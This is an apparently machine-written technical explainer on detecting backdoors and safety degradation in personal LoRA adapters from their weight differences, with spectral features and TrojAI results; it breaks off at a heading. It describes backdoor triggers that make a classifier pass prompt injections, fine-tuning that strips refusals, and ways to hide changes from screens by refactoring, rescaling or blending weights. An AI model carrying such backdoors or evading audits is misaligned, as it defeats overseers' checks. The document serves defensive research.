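# Inspecting the weight differences of personal adapters for safety-relevant changes

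## Personal adapters and the changes a screen has to find

A personal adapter is a small file of extra weights that fits a shared language model to one user. (Weights are the numbers that a neural network computes with, and training is the process that sets them.) A provider that makes one adapter per customer ends up with a slightly different model for each. Any of these models may have lost some of the shared model's safety training or gained behavior that nobody intended. Prompting each model and judging its answers is slow, and for some kinds of content it is unlawful. The alternative is to inspect the weights directly by subtracting the original model's weights from the tuned model's and looking for signs of a harmful change in the difference.

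### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Developers adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and so produces a new model as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the standard way to customize a large model. The original, or base model, keeps its weights frozen. Beside a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns the method places two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and training touches only those two. The tuned matrix is

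W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is a small number the developer picks, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. The second term is the weight difference, ΔW. Because B starts at zero, ΔW is zero before the first training step.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix adjusts all 16.8 million of its numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many. The storage saved grows with the number of variants. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would fill about 35 terabytes as complete models but only 354 gigabytes as one base model and 100 LoRA adapters. Hosting companies have built on this saving. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), a typical serving system holds thousands of adapters in memory alongside one base model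 and applies the right adapter to each request.

### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to individual users in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. Their method is called One PEFT Per User (OPPU), where PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data from a large pool of users so that it could do the task, and merged that update into the model. They then froze the result and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 100 other users on that user's own history, such as the films a person had tagged or the products they had rated. On film tagging, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.0% with no history in the prompt.

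The usual alternative is to retrieve pieces of a user's history and paste them into the prompt. Tan and colleagues object that this requires users to hand personal data to a central service, whereas a user could own an adapter outright. They also object that retrieval fails when the history contains nothing close to the question. When they kept only the least relevant items of each user's history, retrieval's accuracy on a citation task dropped to 62.6%, below the unpersonalized model's 65.9%, while the adapters stayed at 68.3%.

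A common objection to personal adapters is the storage they need. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) count 4.19 million numbers per user in the OPPU configuration they tested. At two bytes each, that is about 8 megabytes per user, or 8 terabytes for a million users. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cuts the personal part to under 5% of a standard LoRA adapter by having each user adjust a subspace that all users share, and Sui and colleagues' method fits only eight numbers per user. Designs like these would change what a screen has to inspect. If a user has only eight numbers that steer shared components, there is no personal weight matrix to decompose, and a harmful change could be in the shared components instead.

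Where full adapters remain in use, they are rather alike. Sui and colleagues learned 32 output directions from one group of users' adapters, 0.8% of the available dimensions, and found that these accounted for 54.1% to 67.9% of the squared size of the weight differences in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for 0.78%. The adapters a provider trains or hosts on one base model may therefore be similar enough for an unusual one to stand out, but this has not been established. The users in each comparison all shared one task, which a real customer base would not, and no published study appears to have screened per-user language adapters for safety. Researchers have applied the existing screens to competition entries, adapters built for the purpose and files from public hosting sites.

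### The changes that matter

Most changes a personal adapter makes are matters of taste. Of the rest, the hardest to notice in use is a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted one in an adapter trained to classify user prompts as benign requests or prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a model's instructions. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean training examples. Each poisoned example was an injection that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled "benign". The adapter accepted every test injection that contained the phrase, yet it scored 95.7% on ordinary inputs, the same as an adapter trained without poison. With only ten poisoned examples, the attack worked 1.7% of the time.

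Lelle considers an attacker who publishes an adapter on a public hub for strangers to use and controls the whole training process. On a provider's own platform, an attacker would control only the data, but poisoned data was enough for this attack. The poisoned data need not come from the user, since a personal history can also include messages and documents that other people wrote.

Researchers have documented the weakening of refusals much more fully. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, in which the model took on the identity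 of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent requests, raised the share nearly as much. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, also weakened refusals somewhat.

The finding still holds for hostile data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard LoRA training on ten harmful examples is enough to cause widespread failure on three adversarial benchmarks. With harmless data, the effect depends on both the method and the amount of training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca examples, once updating all weights and once with LoRA. Training on a hundred examples severely damaged the safety of the fully tuned model but left the LoRA version slightly safer than before. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA version had also become much less safe.

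| Experiment | Model | Training data and method | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% | 87.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
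| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |

The two groups used different judges, so the rows are comparable only within each group. The damage also depends on the model. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored the fragility of seven open models from their internal states, then trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for them on between 5 and 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Among the initially safe models, the one with the lowest fragility score complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on the largest set. The histories in Tan and colleagues' experiments averaged between 56 and 960 items depending on the task, closer to Guo and colleagues' 100-example run than to their 5,000-example one. That is only partly reassuring, because 100 Alpaca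 examples with LoRA raised harmful answers from 0% to 24.5% in the same Llama model after Guo and colleagues had given it a little extra safety training. A provider therefore can't assume that training on innocent users' data leaves refusals intact. Repair takes little data if the provider knows where to apply it. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example run.

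An adapter can also be trained toward the wrong objective. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made such adapters with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of them labeled "better". Paul swapped the labels on pairs about harmlessness for some adapters and on pairs about helpfulness for others. A refusal test alone is not enough to find such changes. The adapters trained on swapped helpfulness labels complied with 15.3% of harmful requests, only slightly more than the 11.2% for healthy adapters, although their training had pushed them toward worse answers throughout.

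Finally, an adapter may specialize a model in content that the provider prohibits. This concern comes from image generation, above all from child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) define the target narrowly as an adapter that someone fine-tuned directly on data from the banned category. This definition excludes harm that arises when users combine several innocuous adapters, but it gives a yes-or-no question about a single file.

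### Three levels of inspection

An auditor can look for such changes at three depths. One is a weight-only screen, which examines the adapter's weights without running the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes such a screen for image adapters that needs no prompts, images or graphics processor.

An activation probe runs the model on neutral or random inputs and records its internal states without judging any output. Suriyakumar and colleagues fed random noise to image models with an adapter attached, using 1,024 samples per adapter in their controlled tests, and averaged the activity of chosen inner layers without producing a picture. They did this because weight changes of the same size can differ in importance. A large change in a direction the model barely uses has little effect, and an adapter's author can rescale its weights to disguise them. The probe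 measures a change by how much it alters the model's computation.

Behavioral testing, the third level, involves prompting the model and judging its answers. It gives the most direct evidence of what a model does, but there are several reasons to limit its use. The most obvious is the amount of work. Testing a million personal models on Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions would require generating and grading 330 million answers, then repeating the tests after every retraining. Image platforms already face numbers on this scale. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters in a single month on one site, Civitai.

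Unknown triggers are a deeper problem because more computing power does not solve it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three trigger words attached and 100 refusals without them. On plain prompts, 4.2% of the model's answers got the worst grade, close enough to the original model's 1.8% to pass a routine audit. With the trigger words, 63.3% did. Guessing a trigger's general form may not help an auditor much either. Lelle's backdoored classifier reacted to almost any reference to an RFC (a numbered internet standards document) but rarely to citations of other standards in the same format.

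In the United States and some other jurisdictions, trying to generate CSAM is illegal whatever the purpose, so a platform can't test an adapter for that capability by prompting it to produce such material.

Privacy is a weaker argument for screening only the weights than it first looks. A personal adapter stores traces of someone's history, and Tan and colleagues warn that a personalized model may reveal private details in its answers, which an auditor who prompts the model would then read. But weights can reveal personal information too. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a method that recovers the subject an image adapter was trained on from the file alone. A weight-only screen is therefore still an inspection of personal data, even though it spares the auditor from reading the user's conversations.

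A provider could check the training data instead of the model. Qi and colleagues tried this on their own attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of 100 plainly harmful instructions, and none of the tools they tested flagged the "obedient agent" examples. Checking the data also means reading it, and the provider never has the data if users train adapters on their own machines, as Tan and colleagues' idea of ownership would allow.

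### Singular values and singular vectors

Most weight-only screens start by using the singular value decomposition to split ΔW into a sum of independent channels. ΔW is a matrix that turns an input vector into an output vector, and each channel responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. These directions are called singular vectors. Each channel also has a strength, called its singular value, and the channels are ordered from strongest to weakest.

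Suppose ΔW has the rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). Multiplying it by the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) gives (10, 0), and multiplying it by the perpendicular unit vector (0.8, −0.6) gives (0, 5), so the singular values are 10 and 5. The part of an input that lies along (0.6, 0.8) comes out ten times as large along the first output axis, and the part along (0.8, −0.6) comes out five times as large along the second. The squares of the singular values, 100 and 25, add up to the sum of the squared entries of the matrix (36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125), so the first singular value accounts for 80% of the total. Numbers computed from the singular values, such as this percentage, are called spectral features.

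The weight difference from a rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix, even when the matrix is 4096 by 4096, so an auditor can inspect all of them.

### Measuring a screen

A screen gives each adapter a score, with higher scores for greater suspicion. The usual measure of its quality is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful adapters caught against the share of harmless ones flagged. The AUC equals the chance that a random harmful adapter scores above a random harmless one. If three harmful adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful adapter scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

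Paul's experiment happens to contain the whole range. A classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones with an AUC of 1.00, a perfect ranking, though on a test set of only 11. Restricted to one type of weight matrix, it told inverted harmlessness from inverted helpfulness with an AUC of 0.50, which is guessing. And a classifier that had learned from preference-trained adapters scored 0.00 on adapters that Paul had altered by a different technique: it ranked them exactly the wrong way round, and anyone relying on it would have cleared them. (Those adapters could not produce coherent text, so the case is an extreme one.)

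AUC measures how well a screen ranks adapters, but a provider also needs a threshold to decide which ones to flag. With a threshold of 0.5 in the six-adapter example, the screen catches two of the three harmful adapters and wrongly flags one of the three harmless ones. A screen's false-positive rate is the share of harmless adapters it flags. In a large fleet, even a low rate produces many false alarms.

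To choose the threshold, the auditor needs a calibration set of adapters already known to be clean or to contain a safety-relevant change. The threshold is only reliable to the extent that these adapters resemble the ones under inspection. Lelle fixed a threshold for one weight statistic on rank-16 adapters, where it caught every backdoored adapter and flagged no clean ones. The same threshold caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

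## Turning an adapter file into measurable features

A detector needs a list of numbers that mean the same thing for every adapter. Getting them from a file of matrices takes some bookkeeping and a little linear algebra, and bookkeeping errors can easily look like real differences between adapters.

### Reading the file

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, maintains PEFT, a software library for training adapters. *PEFT checkpoint format* describes a common adapter layout, with a weights file, a small configuration file and a README that the software does not need. The weights file is in either safetensors or an older format based on Python's pickle tool. A screen should accept only safetensors, because a pickle file can run hidden code when someone opens it.

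The auditor then confirms the base model. The configuration file can hold its name and revision as text, but a hash is better evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. Lelle assumes that anyone can verify a public base model this way, and a provider can record the hash when it trains each adapter. Computing ΔW from a LoRA adapter does not require the base weights, but the same ΔW would have a different effect in another model, so features are only comparable between adapters that share a base.

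In standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so the scaled product BA is the whole change. Hugging Face's LoRA reference lists several other ways to initialize B and A, including PiSSA, which fills them with the strongest components of the original matrix W and subtracts those components from the frozen weights. After training, BA contains a large piece of the base model as well as the change, and its leading singular vectors may mostly describe the base. The auditor has to subtract the starting product before measuring the change. OLoRA and LoRA-GA also alter the base weights before training begins.

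The next step is to apply the scaling factor, which is usually α/r but is α/√r in a variant called rank-stabilized LoRA. With α and r both at 16, the usual factor is 1 and the rank-stabilized factor is 4. The configuration file can also set a different rank or α for individual layers. An auditor can check the rank against the shape of A, but α can't be recovered from the matrices, so a wrong value in the configuration is hard to spot. Published screens often leave the factor out. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) define ΔW as the plain product BA, as do Paul and Lelle. This does no harm when all adapters share one α and one rank, but it would make the sizes of adapters with different settings incomparable.

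Comparing adapters also requires matching their matrices by layer and type. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has the same types of matrices in every layer. Four (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. In many recent models, three more (gate, up and down) belong to the feed-forward block, or MLP, that follows. The adapter file stores one B and one A for each adapted matrix, under a name that gives the layer and type, but these names differ between training tools. Thinking Machines, which runs a training service called Tinker, supplies a function that renames its matrices to match Hugging Face's convention.

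Lelle's adapters changed all seven matrix types in 28 layers, or 196 matrices, while Paul's changed only the query and value matrices, or 56. A detector fitted to one layout can't be applied directly to the other. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* handles this by keeping only the attention matrices that all adapters in a collection share, which leaves harmful changes in any other matrix unexamined. A provider that trains its own adapters can avoid the problem by using the same layout for every user.

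Finally, the auditor should account for every array in the file that is neither a B nor an A. PEFT can train whole modules alongside the adapter and save them in full. A LoRA variant called DoRA adds an extra vector to each adapted layer. The product BA doesn't include these arrays, so a screen based only on BA would miss them.

### Why B and A can't be compared directly

If a rank-1 adapter has the column (3, 4) as B and the row (0, 2) as A, their product BA has the rows (0, 6) and (0, 8). Multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten changes the numbers in the file but not the product, so the model behaves the same.

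At higher ranks there is much more freedom. For any invertible r by r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BA

At rank 16, M has 256 entries to choose, so two files can look unrelated and still produce identical models. This can happen by accident, because A starts from random numbers and different training runs can arrive at similar products through different factors. Someone whose adapter is on a blocklist can also do it deliberately, rewriting B and A in seconds without changing the adapter's function.

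The remedy is to compute features only from the product BA. Lelle tried one statistic that breaks this rule, the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of B and A. The ratio still carries some information when a provider trains every adapter itself, because B grows from zero during training, but a stranger uploading a file could give it any value.

The same problem affects learned weight readers, which are neural networks that take an adapter's weights as input and predict something about it. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called GL-net. It multiplies B from the left and A from the right by learned matrices, which shrinks their long sides to about 32, and then multiplies the two results together, so that M and its inverse cancel. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity before the weights enter the network by converting each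 update to its singular values and vectors.

Han and colleagues compared both designs with three networks that read raw B and A. The networks predicted 40 attributes, such as gray hair, from 10,177 image adapters, each trained on pictures of one person. GL-net and W2T both reached an AUC of 0.90, while the raw-factor networks scored between 0.49 and 0.61. Without the conversion, W2T scored about the same as the raw-factor networks. But raw factors were useful for predicting how accurately a language adapter answers science questions. The raw-factor networks' predictions correlated with the true accuracy at 0.72 to 0.92, compared with 0.99 for W2T.

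Fixing the ambiguity does not guarantee a readable signal. Han and colleagues also trained 20,000 language adapters on one short text each and tried to recover each text's emotional labels from the weights. W2T reached an AUC of only 0.61, and GL-net reached 0.48, which is no better than guessing. A provider whose users have very short histories is unlikely to get much detail from the weights.

*Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) returns to feeding raw B and A into a network, which compresses each adapter and reconstructs it. The risk is smaller in the paper's main setting, where every adapter has rank 1 and M is a single number. The paper's padding scheme is more useful for a mixed set of adapters, because it lets one network handle both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, provided they share a base model.

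### A shortcut to the singular values

Han et al. and Puertolas Merenciano et al. both use a standard shortcut to get the singular values of BA without multiplying it out and decomposing the result. Decomposing the full product wastes computation, because nearly all the singular values of a low-rank update are zero.

It relies on the thin QR factorization, which splits a tall matrix into a tall matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and a small square matrix R. Apply it to B and to A transposed:

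B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂

Substituting these into the product gives

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ = Q₁CQ₂ᵀ

The core C = R₁R₂ᵀ has only r rows and r columns. Let its singular value decomposition be C = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal. Then

BA = (Q₁U)Σ(Q₂V)ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of Q₁U and Q₂V are again perpendicular unit vectors. The right-hand side is therefore a singular value decomposition of BA, with the same nonzero singular values as C. The columns of Q₁U are the left singular vectors of BA. Multiplying Σ by the scaling factor gives the decomposition of ΔW.

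In the rank-1 example, B has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and A has length 2 and direction (0, 1). The core is 5 × 2 = 10, which is the only nonzero singular value. In the rewritten file, the lengths are 50 and 0.2, so the core is still 10.

The number of operations in the shortcut grows as (d + k)r² + r³, which is about 2.1 million for a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, ignoring constant factors. Multiplying out BA alone takes 268 million multiplications, and fully decomposing the result takes on the order of 4096³, or 69 billion, operations. Han and colleagues measured a median of 0.78 milliseconds per matrix for the shortcut and 73 milliseconds for direct decomposition. The singular values from the two methods agreed to within a few parts in a million.

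Lelle reports that processing all 196 matrices in a complete adapter takes under one second on a single CPU thread, without a GPU. That time is for a statistic based only on the sizes of the updates. Computing the full set of singular values should not take much longer. At Han and colleagues' 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, 196 matrices would take about 0.15 seconds, although their matrices and hardware differed from Lelle's.

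### The features

Paul sorts features into magnitude, shape and direction. The singular values of one weight difference are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ.

Magnitude features measure how much the matrix changed. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). Larger matrices have larger norms because they have more entries, so Lelle divides by √(dk), which gives the typical size of an entry. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the most ΔW can stretch any input of length one.

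Shape features measure how the change is distributed over the channels. One of them, the energy share, is the strongest channel's share of the total, and the literature defines it in two ways. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), whereas Paul uses squares, σ₁²/(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). For singular values of 10 and 5, the first definition gives 67% and the second gives 80%, so a threshold set for one can't be applied to the other.

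Entropy takes all the channels into account. With pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ)

The entropy H is zero when only one channel has nonzero strength, and it reaches its maximum of ln r when all r channels are equally strong. The effective rank, e^H, is roughly the number of channels that contribute substantially.

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by σ₁². It is the reciprocal of Paul's energy share, so the two contain the same information. A stable rank near 1 guarantees a dominant channel. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* proves that if the stable rank is at most 1 + ρ², the second singular value is at most ρ times the first. For example, if the stable rank is 1.04, the second singular value is at most a fifth of the first.

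Two hypothetical rank-4 updates with the same Frobenius norm illustrate what these numbers measure. One has singular values 9, 3, 3 and 1, and the other has four singular values of 5.

| Feature | Values 9, 3, 3, 1 | Values 5, 5, 5, 5 | If ΔW doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 | doubles |
| Largest singular value | 9 | 5 | doubles |
| Energy share, plain | 0.56 | 0.25 | no change |
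| Energy share, squared | 0.81 | 0.25 | no change |
| Entropy | 1.12 | 1.39 | no change |
| Effective rank | 3.08 | 4 | no change |
| Stable rank | 1.23 | 4 | no change |

The Frobenius norm doesn't distinguish the two updates. Their entropies differ only modestly because the weaker channels still contribute substantially, while their stable ranks differ by a factor of more than three. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to produce concentrated updates like the one on the left, but Lelle found magnitude more revealing than concentration, so it makes sense to measure both.

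Kurtosis measures whether a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest, which the singular values do not show. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve gives 3, though some software subtracts 3 so that it gives 0. Suppose one 4 by 4 matrix has a single entry of 10 and fifteen zeros, and another has columns filled alternately with 2.5 and −2.5. Both have exactly one nonzero singular value, 10, but the first has a kurtosis of 14.1 and the second has a kurtosis of 1. The QR shortcut does not produce the entries, so the auditor has to multiply out BA, and kurtosis therefore needs the most computation of any feature in the set.

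The last feature is a direction. The leading left singular vector, u₁, is the output direction of the strongest channel. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* motivates it with a simple model of an adapter that has learned one subject. Let a be the cue in the input that should switch the subject on, w the direction that the adapter then adds to the model's internal state, and γ the strength of the effect. Then

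ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ(a·x)w

for an input x, and u₁ is exactly the direction of w. There is also a reason to prefer it to the right singular vector, which describes the cue. When B is zero and A is random, the first training step passes the cue through the random A but leaves the output direction intact. The right singular vector is therefore partly a record of the random starting point.

The sign of u₁ is arbitrary, because flipping both the left and right singular vectors leaves their product unchanged. The auditor has to flip vectors where necessary to match a reference. The direction of u₁ is reliable only if there is a clear gap between the first two singular values. In the even spectrum above, u₁ is undefined because every direction in a four-dimensional space is equally strong. In the concentrated spectrum, the gap is 9 − 3 = 6. By a standard bound, a disturbance whose largest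 singular value is at most 1 can turn u₁ by at most about 12 degrees, since the sine of the angle is at most 1/(6 − 1).

The last step is to combine the numbers from all matrices into one row per adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take five statistics from each of four attention matrices in a single layer, for 20 numbers in all. Lelle summarizes all 196 matrices with means, extremes and standard deviations. Concatenating the u₁ vectors from 16 matrices of an image model gives 12,480 numbers. Longer rows preserve more detail about where a change is, but they also make it easier for a detector to overfit its calibration set.

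### What survives rescaling

Multiplying ΔW by a constant changes the two magnitude features but none of the others. The test of u₁ on image adapters supports this. A detector for the apparent age of an adapter's subjects had an AUC of 0.992, and multiplying or dividing the weights by four did not change it. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision lowered the AUC only to 0.990.

Unlike rewriting B and A, rescaling changes the model, because a weaker update has a weaker effect. But an uploader can shrink the matrices and raise α to compensate. A screen that ignores α would then measure a small update when the one applied to the running model is large. Magnitude features are still useful for adapters from a controlled training process. In Paul's pilot, norms rose steadily with the number of training steps, though they could not be used to identify the objective.

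Features that ignore scale can still be tampered with. If someone blends two adapters whose main channels are perpendicular, u₁ follows whichever channel is stronger after blending. When two equally strong adapters are mixed 60 to 40, u₁ contains no trace of the one with the 40% share. That adapter still appears in the second singular vector, which is a reason to keep more than one vector.

None of these features can distinguish ΔW from −ΔW. Putterman and colleagues point out that negating one factor leaves every singular value unchanged but can ruin the tuned model. The norm and kurtosis also stay the same, and the auditor removes the difference from u₁ when aligning its sign. A method that keeps left and right singular vectors together, as W2T does, preserves the sign of ΔW.

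### Merged adapters and fully tuned models

Developers sometimes add BA permanently to the base weights, which makes the model slightly faster to run. Hugging Face warns that the software can't undo this merge. A provider that kept the exact base model can still recover ΔW, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights. Lelle counts merged models among the cases where weight inspection is unavailable, which is true for someone who has only the merged model.

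Those errors are large enough to matter. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012. The typical entry in Lelle's clean updates was between 0.00016 and 0.00029, only about one to two steps. Rounding spreads small errors over all directions, so thousands of singular values that had been zero become slightly larger than zero.

This affects some features much more than others. Adding 1,000 singular values of 0.01 to the concentrated spectrum above hardly changes the Frobenius norm or the stable rank, but it lowers the plain energy share from 0.56 to 0.35 and raises entropy from 1.12 to 4.02. An auditor who knows the adapter's rank can keep only that many singular values, but extracting the features before merging is simpler.

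If the developer tuned the whole model, there are no factors B and A, and ΔW can have full rank. The auditor must load both models, subtract them matrix by matrix and decompose the large differences directly. Methods that compute only the leading singular values reduce the work from tens of billions of operations per matrix to hundreds of millions. The features are computed with the same formulas but have a different normal range, so a threshold set on LoRA adapters does not apply.

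## What trojan detection competitions showed about classifying networks from weights

Most of the early evidence on weight-only screens comes from competitions and concerns complete networks. The task is much the same in each. The organizers train hundreds of networks, plant a backdoor in about half of them, and give participants some of the networks, labeled as backdoored or clean. Participants use these to build a detector, which the organizers score on other networks. This is ordinary classification, except that one example can consist of a hundred million numbers and there may be only a hundred examples to learn from.

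### The TrojAI program

The longest of these competitions was TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the networks and ran the tests. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 networks over about two dozen rounds. Each round had its own task, such as classifying images, finding objects in them, answering questions about a text, detecting malware or steering a simulated agent. The smallest networks had a few thin layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

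Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on hidden networks, so nobody could look at a test network and adjust the detector by hand. Because teams could submit repeatedly, NIST also kept a reserve set of networks to check whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors to the test set. In the image round where NIST examined this, detectors often did better on the training networks than on hidden ones, but no better on the test set than on the reserve set.

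NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability of p, its penalty for that network is −ln p. Answering 0.5 every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per network, and the target in the early rounds was half that. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 if the detector is 90% sure and 6.9 if it is 99.9% sure. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their effort on calibration. The program later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the networks.

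### Three ways to read the weights

The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed simple statistics for each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, including the extremes, mean and spread of the weights, kurtosis, norms, stable rank, entropy and the leading singular values. It then trained classifiers built from decision trees to learn which combinations were associated with a backdoor. Many of these statistics also appear in screens for adapters, but ICSI computed them from the complete weights rather than from ΔW. In six of the seven rounds that Reese and colleagues list for the method, processing all the models took less than an hour. The seventh took 34 hours because it needed singular values for very many layers.

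SRI International concentrated on a problem that affects any detector that reads weights by position. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves numbers around in the file but leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost never have matching neurons in matching places, and an attacker can shuffle them on purpose. SRI therefore built classifiers whose output cannot depend on the order. A simple case shows what this requirement does. A general quadratic function of N inputs has up to N² + N + 1 coefficients. If the function must give the same result for every ordering of its inputs, it can only have the form

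f(x) = a + bΣxᵢ + cΣxᵢ² + d(Σxᵢ)²

with four coefficients, however large N is. SRI applied the same reasoning to matrices, whose rows and columns can change order separately.

This saves parameters but not necessarily memory. SRI's classifier for raw weight matrices could not process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, so the team used it in only one round, on small networks that detect malicious PDF files, where it reached an AUC of 0.80. A version that needed less memory reduced each layer to histograms of its weights and eigenvalues and ignored the order of the layers. Its AUC on the same networks was 0.67.

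A team at Peraton Labs fed the weights themselves into a linear classifier. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and compares it with the best rival entry in six rounds. The table gives the AUC of all three approaches, using SRI's histogram version and the linear classifier's standard settings.

| Round | Task | ICSI statistics | SRI histograms | Linear classifier | Best rival of the linear classifier |
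|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware (PDF) | 0.99 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agent | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Simulated agent | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware (Android apps) | 0.99 | – | – | – |
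| 18 | Malware | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Most of the scores are high, but detectors that ranked networks well did not always produce usable probabilities. In round 16, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as a detector that outputs 0.5 for every network. An auditor who flagged every network with a predicted probability above 0.5 could have done much worse than expected from the AUC.

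ICSI's accuracy also fell as the networks grew, even when the dataset and trigger type were held fixed. This may be because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small network needs a few conspicuous ones. But larger networks also produce more features, so the same number of examples trains a classifier less well, and the comparison mixed different network designs. The final report concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the auditor has a reference set.

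It rates trigger inversion higher overall. This method works backward from a network's outputs to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. Trigger inversion has to run the model many times, so it is far slower than a weight-only screen. But it can produce a candidate trigger that an auditor can test, while a weight classifier produces only a probability. One of the TrojAI teams proposed using weight analysis to select suspicious models and then trigger inversion to confirm the suspicion.

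A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a weight signature with a clearer explanation. In an image classifier whose trigger sends every picture to one class, the network must map a much wider range of internal features to that class than to the others. In common designs, this makes the sum of the weights in that class's row of the final matrix unusually large. The team looked for such outliers with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the full range. For row sums of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 16, the gap is 10 and the range is 12, so Q is 0.83 and the last class is suspect. The signature is unlikely to help with personal language adapters, because LoRA training usually leaves the final matrix unchanged and a backdoor in a chat model need not favor any single output token.

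### How the linear classifier works

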